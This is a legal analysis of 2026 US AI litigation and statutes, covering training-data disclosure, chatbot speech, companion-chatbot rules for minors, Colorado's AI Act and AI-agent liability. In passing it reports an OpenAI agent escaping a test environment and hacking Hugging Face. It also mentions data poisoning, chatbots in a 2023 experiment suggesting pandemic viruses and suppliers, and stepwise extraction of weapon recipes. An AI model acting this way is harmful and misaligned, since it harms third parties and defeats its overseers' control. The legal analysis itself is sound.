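A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the takings clause. Pesticide makers had to give research data to the Environmental Protection Agency before selling a product. Monsanto objected when the agency proposed to use the company's data to approve competitors' products and to disclose some of the data to the public.

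The Court's answer depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets. Monsanto could reasonably expect the agency to honor that guarantee, and breaking it could be a taking. Congress withdrew much of the guarantee in 1978. Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted afterwards, because it knew the new terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell.

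On that reasoning, California can defend AB 2013 more easily for future models than for old ones. A company that releases a model in 2027 knows it must publish a summary of its training data. xAI released Grok-1 in November 2023, before any legislator had introduced the bill, and it can't now avoid the duty by staying out of California. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, replies that no tradition protected high-level summaries of training data, and that a company in a new industry should have expected regulation. This reply is partly persuasive, but trade secret law has never been limited to old industries, and xAI could reasonably have relied on it.

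The *Monsanto* approach is also open to dispute. According to Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, some scholars think a government may not make a company give up its property rights in information as a condition of a licence. The Supreme Court has not decided another trade-secret takings case since 1984.

xAI offers two theories. The first is that publication is an automatic taking, like a physical seizure, because a trade secret consists of the right to keep others out and publication ends that right completely. The second relies on the *Penn Central* factors, the same ones that courts apply to most limits on land. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won a trade secret case on the first theory. It has had some judicial support, however. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco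 companies to disclose the ingredients of each brand. Musser explains that one of the two judges in the majority thought disclosure wiped out the property entirely, while the other relied on *Penn Central*.

*Reilly* would be a strong precedent against a law that required developers to publish the exact mixture of data used to train a model, but a high-level summary is much less specific than a list of ingredients.

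### Why xAI's takings claim failed

On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued, but he accepted that xAI had standing to sue. The company had published a limited summary on December 30, the day after it sued, and plainly wanted to disclose nothing more, while the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it.

Bernal rejected the takings claim at this stage because xAI had not identified a secret that the law would expose. Its complaint described how datasets can give AI companies a competitive edge, but did not allege that xAI's own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). Bernal accepted that details about datasets "could be trade secrets" (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). But he could not find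 that xAI's were secrets based on what he called "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) uses legal texts to illustrate the problem. It says that many developers may take these texts from courts' websites, while some may gain an advantage by using less obvious sources, such as the free legal site Justia. The motion does not say that xAI uses such sources or that its rivals don't.

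A better pleading would name an actual source. If xAI had bought an archive of engineering manuals that no rival knew about, and naming its owner would let rivals buy the same archive, AB 2013's requirement to list "sources or owners" would conflict with xAI's interest in keeping the source secret. xAI could put those facts in a sealed filing without making the secret public. The requirement to describe data cleaning is less of a threat because, as Hattingh notes, a company can say that it filters its data without explaining how.

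### The tests for compelled disclosure

xAI came closer to winning on speech. American courts normally apply strict scrutiny when a law tells someone what to say, but they are more lenient with commercial speech, which traditionally means advertising and other speech that proposes a sale. Two Supreme Court cases supply the more lenient tests.

In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a New York ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use electricity. The Court set out a form of intermediate scrutiny under which the state must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary.

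*Zauderer* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to mention the costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state may compel a purely factual and uncontroversial disclosure if the requirement reasonably relates to a substantial interest and is not unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most of the laws they review under this test.

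In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court made *Zauderer* harder to use. California had required licensed crisis pregnancy centers, which oppose abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The statement was true, but the Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because the notice described the state's services rather than the centers' own, and partly because abortion is not an "uncontroversial" subject.

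Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, trace later rulings in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In 2019 it upheld a city's rule requiring shops to warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets. Later, courts blocked warnings that acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, might cause cancer, because scientists disagreed about the danger. A scientific dispute can therefore make a disclosure "controversial" even if the dispute has nothing to do with party politics. Scientists also disagree about how dangerous frontier AI models are.

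*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) limited the more lenient tests in another way. Another of Musk's companies had challenged a California law that required social media platforms to report how they defined and handled hate speech, misinformation and similar material. A lower court had applied *Zauderer*, but the Ninth Circuit held that the reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. It suggested that a state could make a platform disclose its existing moderation policies, but could not so easily make it take positions on contested subjects that the state had chosen.

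### How Judge Bernal applied the tests

Bernal read *Stolfi*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision about drug prices, to mean that a law requiring a company to publish information directly to the public faces strict scrutiny unless the information is commercial speech. He found that AB 2013's summaries probably are commercial speech because they help people decide which model to use. For instance, someone who wants medical answers might check whether a model's training data included medical research.

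xAI had argued that California's real aim was to change what models say by exposing data it considered biased. The company pointed to a legislative document that described data as "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal answered that the phrase came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, and that nothing in the statute regulated a model's answers.

The judge was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases of misleading advertising. He found it implausible that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary. He also said that evidence might later show the law to be more extensive than necessary, and that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, but a preliminary injunction requires that success be likely.

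The vagueness claim did worse. xAI said it could not tell whether a summary should run to "100 words or 100 pages". Bernal held that the list of topics probably gave enough guidance and noted that xAI used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint. He left for later a serious question that arises because the statute refers to both data used to "train" a system and data used in its "development", and the second group may be much larger.

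### The appeal

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. The judges appeared sceptical of the company's case and cited the court's recent decisions on drug-price and climate disclosure (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They also questioned California's position. Under the statute, a summary is "not limited to" the twelve topics, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The court had published no decision by November 28. A ruling for California would leave AB 2013 in force but would not settle whether it is constitutional, because the appeal concerns only the preliminary injunction.

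Nine days before the hearing, the Ninth Circuit ruled on California's requirement that companies with more than $1 billion in revenue report greenhouse gas emissions. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let California require reports on emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy. It held that requiring reports on suppliers' and customers' emissions was probably unconstitutional, because those emissions had too little to do with the company's own business.

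The court also blocked a second law, which required companies to publish reports on how climate change might affect their finances. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), the judges saw these reports as predictive, subjective and potentially ideological, so they treated the reports as noncommercial speech and applied strict scrutiny.

AB 2013 looks more like the emissions rule that survived, since a developer knows which datasets it used and need not predict anything. But Judge Bennett, dissenting in part in the climate case, would have blocked all the emissions reporting, reasoning that information does not become commercial speech merely because investors find it useful. If the Supreme Court adopted his view, that would undercut Bernal's main reason for calling training-data summaries commercial speech.

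### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, which took effect on the same day as AB 2013, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

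A takings claim against either law would be weak because both let developers withhold trade secrets. This also means a company could redact the most informative passages about a danger, though SB 53 requires it to describe and justify what it removes and to keep the original for five years.

Speech claims are more serious. AB 2013 survived Bernal's review because its summaries help customers choose a product. SB 53 aims to protect everyone, including people who never use AI but could die in an epidemic started with a model's help. The state's interest is therefore much stronger than in AB 2013, but the state's argument that the disclosures are commercial speech is weaker. If a court applied strict scrutiny, it would surely accept that preventing mass deaths is a compelling aim. The parties would dispute whether confidential reports to an agency could achieve that aim without compelling a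 public statement.

The answer may differ for each duty. A developer that reported that its model correctly answered 150 of 200 questions about handling viruses would be stating a fact that an outsider could check. Saying that the model poses a high risk of enabling a biological attack would be a judgment, which competent people could dispute even if they agreed about the score. The table compares five duties with existing cases. Its estimates of risk are predictions, since none of the cases concerned AI safety.

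| Duty | Closest precedent | Legal risk for the state |
|---|---|---|
| Report a safety incident to an agency | Reports of a company's own emissions, allowed | Low |
| Publish the result of a named test | Reports of a company's own emissions, allowed | Fairly low, but higher if experts dispute the test |
| Publish an existing safety policy | *X Corp.*, which suggested that a state may require this | Moderate |
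| Publish a forecast of how much harm a model may cause | Climate-related financial risk reports, blocked | High |
| Publish a danger warning that the state has written | *NIFLA* and the glyphosate warnings, blocked | Very high |

SB 53's incident reports are fairly safe from constitutional challenge, its risk assessments are the most vulnerable part of the law, and the framework falls in between. A developer writes the framework in its own words and may set its own risk thresholds, which makes it less intrusive than the reports in *X Corp.* But the state chooses the subject, and a company that thinks talk of AI catastrophe is nonsense must still publish a document about it, though it may say that it considers the risk small. SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. The state would find it hard to win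 a prosecution under that ban for excessive optimism.

### Drafting a safer law

Legislators can replace many required opinions with factual disclosures. For example, a law could require a developer to list the tests it ran for dangerous abilities, who ran them, what they found and which safeguards it changed afterwards, rather than to forecast catastrophe. Sokhansanj and Arnold recommend this approach and also advise legislators to tie disclosures to a particular product and to avoid imposing the government's own framing of a contested issue.

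If a law covers only completed tests, a developer could avoid bad news by running fewer of them. The state could fix this by requiring certain tests. Requiring a test regulates conduct, so it should be easier to defend under the First Amendment than requiring a developer to publish an opinion. Musser similarly argues that regulators turn to transparency too often and should consider setting performance standards, which can work even if the company's methods stay secret.

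Other drafting choices reduce the risk of a takings claim. A law can apply only to future models and let developers redact genuine trade secrets. If it requires developers to submit secrets to an agency, it can state from the start when the agency may publish them, so that developers cannot claim the agency broke a promise of confidentiality. It can also provide a way to claim compensation. The statute in *Monsanto* sent some disputes over payment to arbitration, while the Massachusetts tobacco law offered companies nothing and was struck down entirely.

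A severability clause would also help, because it keeps the rest of a statute in force if a court strikes down one part. Without one, a court that struck down SB 53's risk assessment requirements might strike down its incident reporting requirements too.

### Secrecy and the public's interest

xAI's commercial fear is reasonable. Developers often cannot protect their methods with patents or copyright, so secrecy may be the only legal protection they have. In its appeal, according to Popular AI, the company argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. It also maintains that consumers care about how well a model performs, which it already reports in documents called model cards, and that only competitors have the expertise to exploit details about datasets.

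But readers other than customers and competitors can use the information. Researchers can check whether the training data included test questions, which would make a model's scores misleading. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain material from training data is probably the best safeguard against help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a company has done so unless it discloses its data practices. AB 2013 would help only a little, because a developer could comply by saying that it filters harmful content, without showing that the filter works.

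Disclosure can help or harm security. In a data-poisoning attack, someone plants material online hoping that a model will train on it and misbehave. Hattingh argues that information about data sources helps outsiders assess this danger. Musser warns that even high-level information about how a company collects data can help an attacker decide where to plant the material. This is a good reason to give the most sensitive details to an agency or a trusted auditor instead of publishing them.

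Not all free speech advocates have sided with xAI. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed a brief supporting California. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises its view that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. The argument is sound for facts about a product, since customers can't consider information that a seller hides from them. But it would be dangerous if governments could use it to make companies endorse official opinions.

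OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries under AB 2013 without suing. OpenAI's summary lists broad groups of sources, including public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It says that collection began around 2018. OpenAI's willingness to publish this makes it harder to believe that a similar summary would ruin xAI, which has also posted one that names broad groups of sources. But the attorney general has not said whether such general summaries are enough. They also tell the public little. An illustrator, for example, could not learn from these summaries whether a model was trained on one of her drawings.

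## Character.AI and rules on what chatbots may say

Disclosure laws such as AB 2013 require developers to speak, while other laws and lawsuits try to limit what their models tell users. These limits raise the question of whether a chatbot's answers are speech and, if so, whose. The first American case on this question arose from the death of a 14-year-old boy.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

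Character.AI is an app where people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or professionals. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company behind it. Sewell Setzer III downloaded the app in April 2023 and talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, the characters exchanged declarations of love and sexual messages with him, and he became dependent on them within a few months. He left his basketball team and withdrew to his room. His therapist did not know he used the app. He died by suicide in February 2024.

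Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google that October, alleging a defective product, negligence and deceptive trade practices. The defendants replied that the First Amendment barred every claim, because the chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive. They compared it to the dialogue of video game characters and to conversation on social media.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* to continue. She accepted Garcia's allegations as true, as a judge must when deciding whether to dismiss a case. She agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, likening it to a beer seller that the Supreme Court had allowed to assert the rights of young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying beer.

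But Conway said the defendants had not explained why words assembled by a large language model are speech. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas through plot, characters and dialogue, so the company had to show that its chatbots do something similar, not just that they resemble games. She was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech "at this stage".

She also let Garcia pursue product liability claims, provided they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed. The alleged defects included missing age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters that imitated human habits such as saying "Uhm". This distinction works well for an age check but is much harder to apply to a character's hesitations, which are both a design choice and part of the dialogue.

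The order left open the possibility that chatbot output is speech. Evidence about how the model worked might have changed Conway's mind, and she would then have had to decide how far the First Amendment limits a negligence claim. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, found this part of the order strange and highlighted the words "at this stage". The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, urged an early appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, had told Conway that output lacks human intent and so should not count as speech, and that she could not settle the issue without a factual record.

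No appeals court reviewed Judge Conway's reasoning before the parties settled in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the suit. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases. Conway's order does not bind other judges, so another developer can raise the same defense with better arguments.

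### The developer as speaker

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson argue that the First Amendment protects chatbot output through the rights of the people around the model: those who create it and those who use it. (Conway noted that the chatbot itself is not a person and has no rights of its own.)

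The best precedent for the creators is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which involved challenges to Florida and Texas laws restricting how large social media platforms remove or rank users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover. But the majority said that a company expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts into its own feed, much as a newspaper editor does when choosing articles.

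Like Barthold, FIRE argues that AI developers make similar choices when they train a model and filter its answers. An article in Lawfare compares them to publishers, who set a newspaper's direction without writing its stories.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a difficulty with this comparison in a separate opinion in *Moody*, which no other justice joined. If a platform's owners decide to exclude a certain opinion and write an algorithm to find it, the algorithm carries out their choice. Barrett asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice if the owners instead tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to decide what is hateful. She didn't answer the question. Conway nevertheless relied on her opinion, because Character.AI's output seemed to Conway more like the AI tool's decisions than the owners'.

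Peter Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, develops the doubt into a full argument in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He points out that developers design chatbots to say almost anything, including things the developers have never thought about or would reject. They do not write a model's weights by hand, and they cannot predict its answers by reading the weights. Fine-tuning gives the model general guidance, as parents give a child, and nobody thinks that a child's remarks are the parents' speech. On his argument, the outputs are not the company's speech either, because corporate speech rights derive from the rights of the people in the corporation, and none of them has said anything.

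The comparison with publishers is convincing for some answers but not others. If a developer instructs its model to argue against the death penalty, the argument carries out the developer's decision, and a law forbidding it would censor the developer. If a model explains how to make a nerve agent after its developer spent months training it to refuse, the explanation is not the developer's message in any ordinary sense. Most answers fall between these cases, so a court would do better to ask which of the developer's choices a law interferes with than to put all output in one category.

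Developers also have a practical reason to be careful with this argument, since claiming every answer as their own expression will make it harder to deny responsibility when an answer hurts someone. Character Technologies relied on its users' rights instead.

### Users as speakers and listeners

A user's claim to be the speaker is strongest when she adopts the output as her own. If a novelist asks a chatbot for a paragraph, edits it and publishes it in a book, a ban on the book restricts her speech. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a similar argument, and Salib accepts that a chatbot can be a tool for speaking. He would apply intermediate scrutiny to rules on such tools.

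However, most people ask a chatbot for something they do not already know or have not thought of. The reply is not the user's speech, just as a librarian's answer is not the patron's. The characters' replies to Setzer were not his speech, though his own messages to them were.

Listeners have a better claim, because a person can learn from a text no matter who or what produced it. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson think users' rights to listen and speak probably matter more than the creators' rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the rights of the American recipients, not those of the foreign senders.

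Salib agrees that listeners have some protection but thinks the government can overcome it easily. He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the government refused to admit a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. The Court required only a "legitimate and bona fide" reason for the refusal. *Mandel* is weak support for rules on chatbots because it was an immigration case, and courts give the government unusual freedom to decide who enters the country. *Lamont* is closer to the case of an American reading a chatbot's answer at home.

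The best reason to protect listeners is that without such protection, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise the governor. Developers would have little ground for objecting if nobody's speech was at stake. Salib's test would require the state to give a legitimate reason, but in *Mandel* the Court refused to look behind the reason officials gave. A state might therefore win by saying it wanted only to prevent inaccurate political information.

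Conway accepted that the company could raise its listeners' rights but still required it to prove that the output was speech. A future court could avoid much of the difficulty of deciding whether output is speech by following *Lamont* and asking what the law stops people from reading. That approach would cover information and opinions even when no human planned the exact words. It would not settle how strictly courts should review a rule against dangerous information, such as instructions for making a weapon.

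### Weapons instructions and secure storage

A rule that a model must not explain how to make a nerve agent regulates content, because an official has to read the answer to know whether the developer broke the rule. If the answer is protected speech, such a rule normally faces strict scrutiny, as AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* explains. A rule that a developer must keep its model weights on secure servers regulates conduct, and it applies in the same way whatever the model says. (Whether weights and code are themselves speech is a separate dispute, which arises mainly under export controls.)

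A duty to test a model before release also regulates conduct. But if the same law bans the release of any model that correctly answers more than a certain share of questions about making viruses more infectious, the ban depends on the content of the model's output, and a developer could argue that the law restricts speech.

Salib believes effective safety laws cannot avoid this problem. Nobody can tell from a model's weights everything it will say, so regulators have to examine its answers and act on them before someone uses them to cause a disaster. He describes a 2023 experiment in which, within an hour, chatbots suggested four viruses that could cause a pandemic, explained how to make them from synthetic DNA, and named suppliers unlikely to screen orders. Storing the models securely would not have prevented this, and testing them would have revealed the danger without removing it.

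A narrow ban on weapons instructions might well survive strict scrutiny, because preventing mass murder is clearly a compelling government interest. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding test and still upheld a federal ban on training foreign terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods. A ban on any information that could help someone build a weapon would be harder to defend, because it would cover much of a chemistry course. Salib concedes that narrow rules might survive but warns that legislators who draft rules to survive strict scrutiny will leave dangerous gaps. For example, an attacker can ask for a recipe one harmless-looking step at a time.

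Legislators could avoid strict scrutiny if the dangerous output belonged to a category that the First Amendment does not protect, such as incitement. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish speech that is intended to produce imminent lawless action and likely to do so. A chatbot that urged a crowd to burn down a building that night might meet the likelihood and imminence requirements. A recipe for a nerve agent is harder to treat as incitement because it does not urge anyone to act, and the reader may not use it for months.

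The exception for speech integral to criminal conduct is a closer fit. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), which concerned picketers trying to make an ice company break a competition law. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court used similar reasoning against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which a man had followed in murdering three people. The publisher conceded, for purposes of the case, that it had meant to help criminals.

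Few AI developers would concede that. Federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends a violent crime or knows that the learner does. A chemistry tutor who kept giving advice after a student announced a plan to poison a subway would be guilty. When a chatbot does the same, the developer's employees may never have read the conversation. The exception therefore covers the user who plans the attack, and perhaps a developer that knows of such users and keeps helping them, but not a careful developer whose safeguards fail.

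Courts are also unlikely to create a new First Amendment exception for dangerous AI output. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court held that videos of animal cruelty don't lose First Amendment protection merely because their harm might outweigh their value. A state that wants to stop chatbots from giving weapons instructions before anyone plans a crime would have to persuade a court either that the output isn't protected speech or that its rule is narrow enough to pass strict scrutiny.

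### California's Adam's Law

California's rules on what chatbots may tell children go far beyond weapons instructions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026, and its main duties begin on July 1, 2027. It covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. That definition may include some general assistants.

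In 2025, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), legislators passed a bill that would have kept companion chatbots away from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour. Newsom vetoed it because he feared it would amount to a total ban for minors. SB 1119, which grew out of that veto, instead requires operators to take "reasonable measures" against fourteen kinds of output, so an operator does not automatically break the law when its chatbot gives a single bad answer.

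The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, applies the same rules to some very different conversations. With a user under 18, a chatbot must not encourage suicide or drug use, engage in obscenity, or urge the child to hide conversations from parents. It also must not claim to be human or conscious, express romantic interest, encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support, or offer "excessive praise or flattery". Unless a parent changes the settings, a child may use an operator's chatbots for only one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbots may not keep any memory of earlier conversations.

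Operators must assess risks to children before releasing a new chatbot. Large enough operators must also pay for independent audits. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue.

FIRE argues that the law censors protected speech. It relies mainly on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that minors have First Amendment rights and that a state cannot restrict the ideas they encounter merely because it thinks those ideas are bad for them. California cited studies that linked violent games with aggression, but they did not prove that the games caused it.

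If a court treats chatbot output as speech, it will probably judge the fourteen items separately. The rule against obscenity should survive because obscenity is unprotected even for adults. The rule against encouraging suicide also has a good chance of surviving, although the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down a general ban on encouraging suicide in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) while upholding a ban on assisting it. Unlike the Minnesota ban, California's rule applies only to children and a particular product, and the deaths of users such as Setzer give the state a stronger factual case than it had about video games.

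The state can usually forbid false statements about a commercial product, such as a chatbot telling a child that it is human. The rule against claiming consciousness is more doubtful, since philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could be conscious and California has in effect chosen one side. The flattery rule is the weakest, because its only standard is that praise must not be disproportionate to the context. FIRE asks how much praise is excessive, and an operator could not be sure whether its chatbot may call a teenager's first poem brilliant.

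When the Senate Judiciary Committee considered an earlier version of the bill in April, its constitutional analysis covered notices to children and targeted advertising but did not discuss the list of forbidden statements. The committee praised the advertising rules for avoiding subjective standards based on possible harm to a child, the kind that had led courts to block parts of an earlier California law on children's privacy. The final statute nevertheless requires operators to assess "severe" emotional harm to "a reasonable child".

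The time limits are easier to defend because they apply whatever the child and the chatbot discuss, so they would probably face intermediate scrutiny. FIRE rightly objects that a rule ending a conversation after an hour limits speech directly, but a parent can lift the limit, and protecting children from compulsive use is an important aim. California would still need evidence that two hours is a reasonable limit.

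The statute also affects adults, because an operator must either determine users' ages, normally from a signal sent by the device's operating system, or treat everyone as a child. FIRE fears that age checks will reduce privacy, and that treating everyone as a child would leave adults with a two-hour cap and settings only a parent can change. The second fear is somewhat overstated, because the statute allows an operator to change those settings once it actually knows that a user is an adult. The privacy objection is stronger. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites because states may keep that material from children, but most chatbot conversations contain no such material.

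SB 1119 has a severability clause, so its audits and time limits could stay in force even if a court struck down the flattery rule. If courts adopted Salib's view, even the flattery rule might be upheld as a reasonable limit on a product, though its vagueness would still be a due process problem.

### xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, required organisations to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" when AI systems influenced important decisions, such as whom to hire. The act did not list forbidden statements, but xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes xAI's complaint that the act made developers "embed the state's preferred views" in their systems.

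xAI argued that building a model is an expressive act and that Colorado's AI act would force it to change its training data and instructions to suit the state's opinions about race and fairness, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The company cited *Moody* and *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. xAI also said the act appeared biased because its definition of discrimination exempted uses of AI meant to increase diversity or redress "historical discrimination", a phrase the company called unconstitutionally vague. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that the Justice Department joined the challenge later in April.

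xAI's speech claim was plausible for a chatbot that discusses race with the public. If the act had required Grok to give different answers about history or politics, it would have resembled an order to an editor. But a score that ranks job applicants is mainly a step in a hiring decision. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without becoming a regulation of speech. A rule against discriminatory hiring software is much closer to that ban than to an order to design a wedding website.

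The diversity exemption gave xAI a better argument, because it suggested that the state disapproved of unequal treatment for some purposes but not others. But this is mainly an equal protection complaint, which the company raised separately. A court could have struck down the exemption without deciding that a hiring score is speech.

No judge decided any of this. HR Dive reports that the court stayed enforcement at both sides' request and gave xAI 28 days after any replacement law to file new papers. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repeals the act and replaces it from January 1, 2027. The new law contains no reference to algorithmic discrimination, according to CFO Dive. It also drops the detailed impact assessments the old act required, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*.

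The suit was still pending when the new law passed, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted that the suit could delay the replacement. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests that the repeal may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot, meaning they no longer present a live dispute for a court to decide. Colorado now mainly requires organisations to tell people when an automated system materially influences a consequential decision about them. xAI could attack that duty as compelled speech, but a notice telling a job applicant that software contributed to her rejection would be hard to portray as the state's opinion about race.

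## AI systems as non-persons

xAI had to base its lawsuit against Colorado on its own rights, because American law gives AI systems such as Grok none. If a state ordered a developer to delete a model, a court would consider the developer's property, the speech of the developer and its users, and whether the developer had a fair hearing, but not whether deletion was bad for the model. A complaint that a rule "shackles AI" therefore has a legal basis only if it names a developer, user or listener whom the rule restricts.

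### Who "accesses" a website

Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose AI assistant can shop for its user. When someone asks it to find a product on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store, and that Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

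The Ninth Circuit threw out that injunction on August 4, 2026. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person and held that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". In their view, the user accessed Amazon's computers with the tool's help, and Perplexity did not, because its servers never contacted Amazon's. The opinion, which Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* quotes at length, cites a federal definition of "whoever" that includes corporations, so under this reading a company can violate the Act but an AI agent cannot.

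The court also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals for helping Perplexity. Its ruling was narrow. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the judges did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and they said that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. They also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might count as the one gaining access. The Ninth Circuit let the ruling stand on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

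The assistant's lack of personhood helped its developer here by making the user the responsible party. Techdirt warns that platforms now know to sue the user.

Liability is harder to assign when no user directed the agent. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI could not defend itself by blaming the agent, because the law does not treat a tool as capable of acting. A better defence would be that the Act requires intent and no human at OpenAI intended the break-in. If that defence succeeded, no one would have committed an offence, even though the same intrusion by a human hacker would be a crime.

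### Authorship without an author

Thaler v. Perlmutter shows how a machine's lack of legal status can leave a human without a copyright. In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain* explains that Thaler named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author and himself only as the owner. The Copyright Office refused the application. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author "in the first instance".

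On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* goes too far in saying that this essentially applies the rule nationwide. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up the question later.

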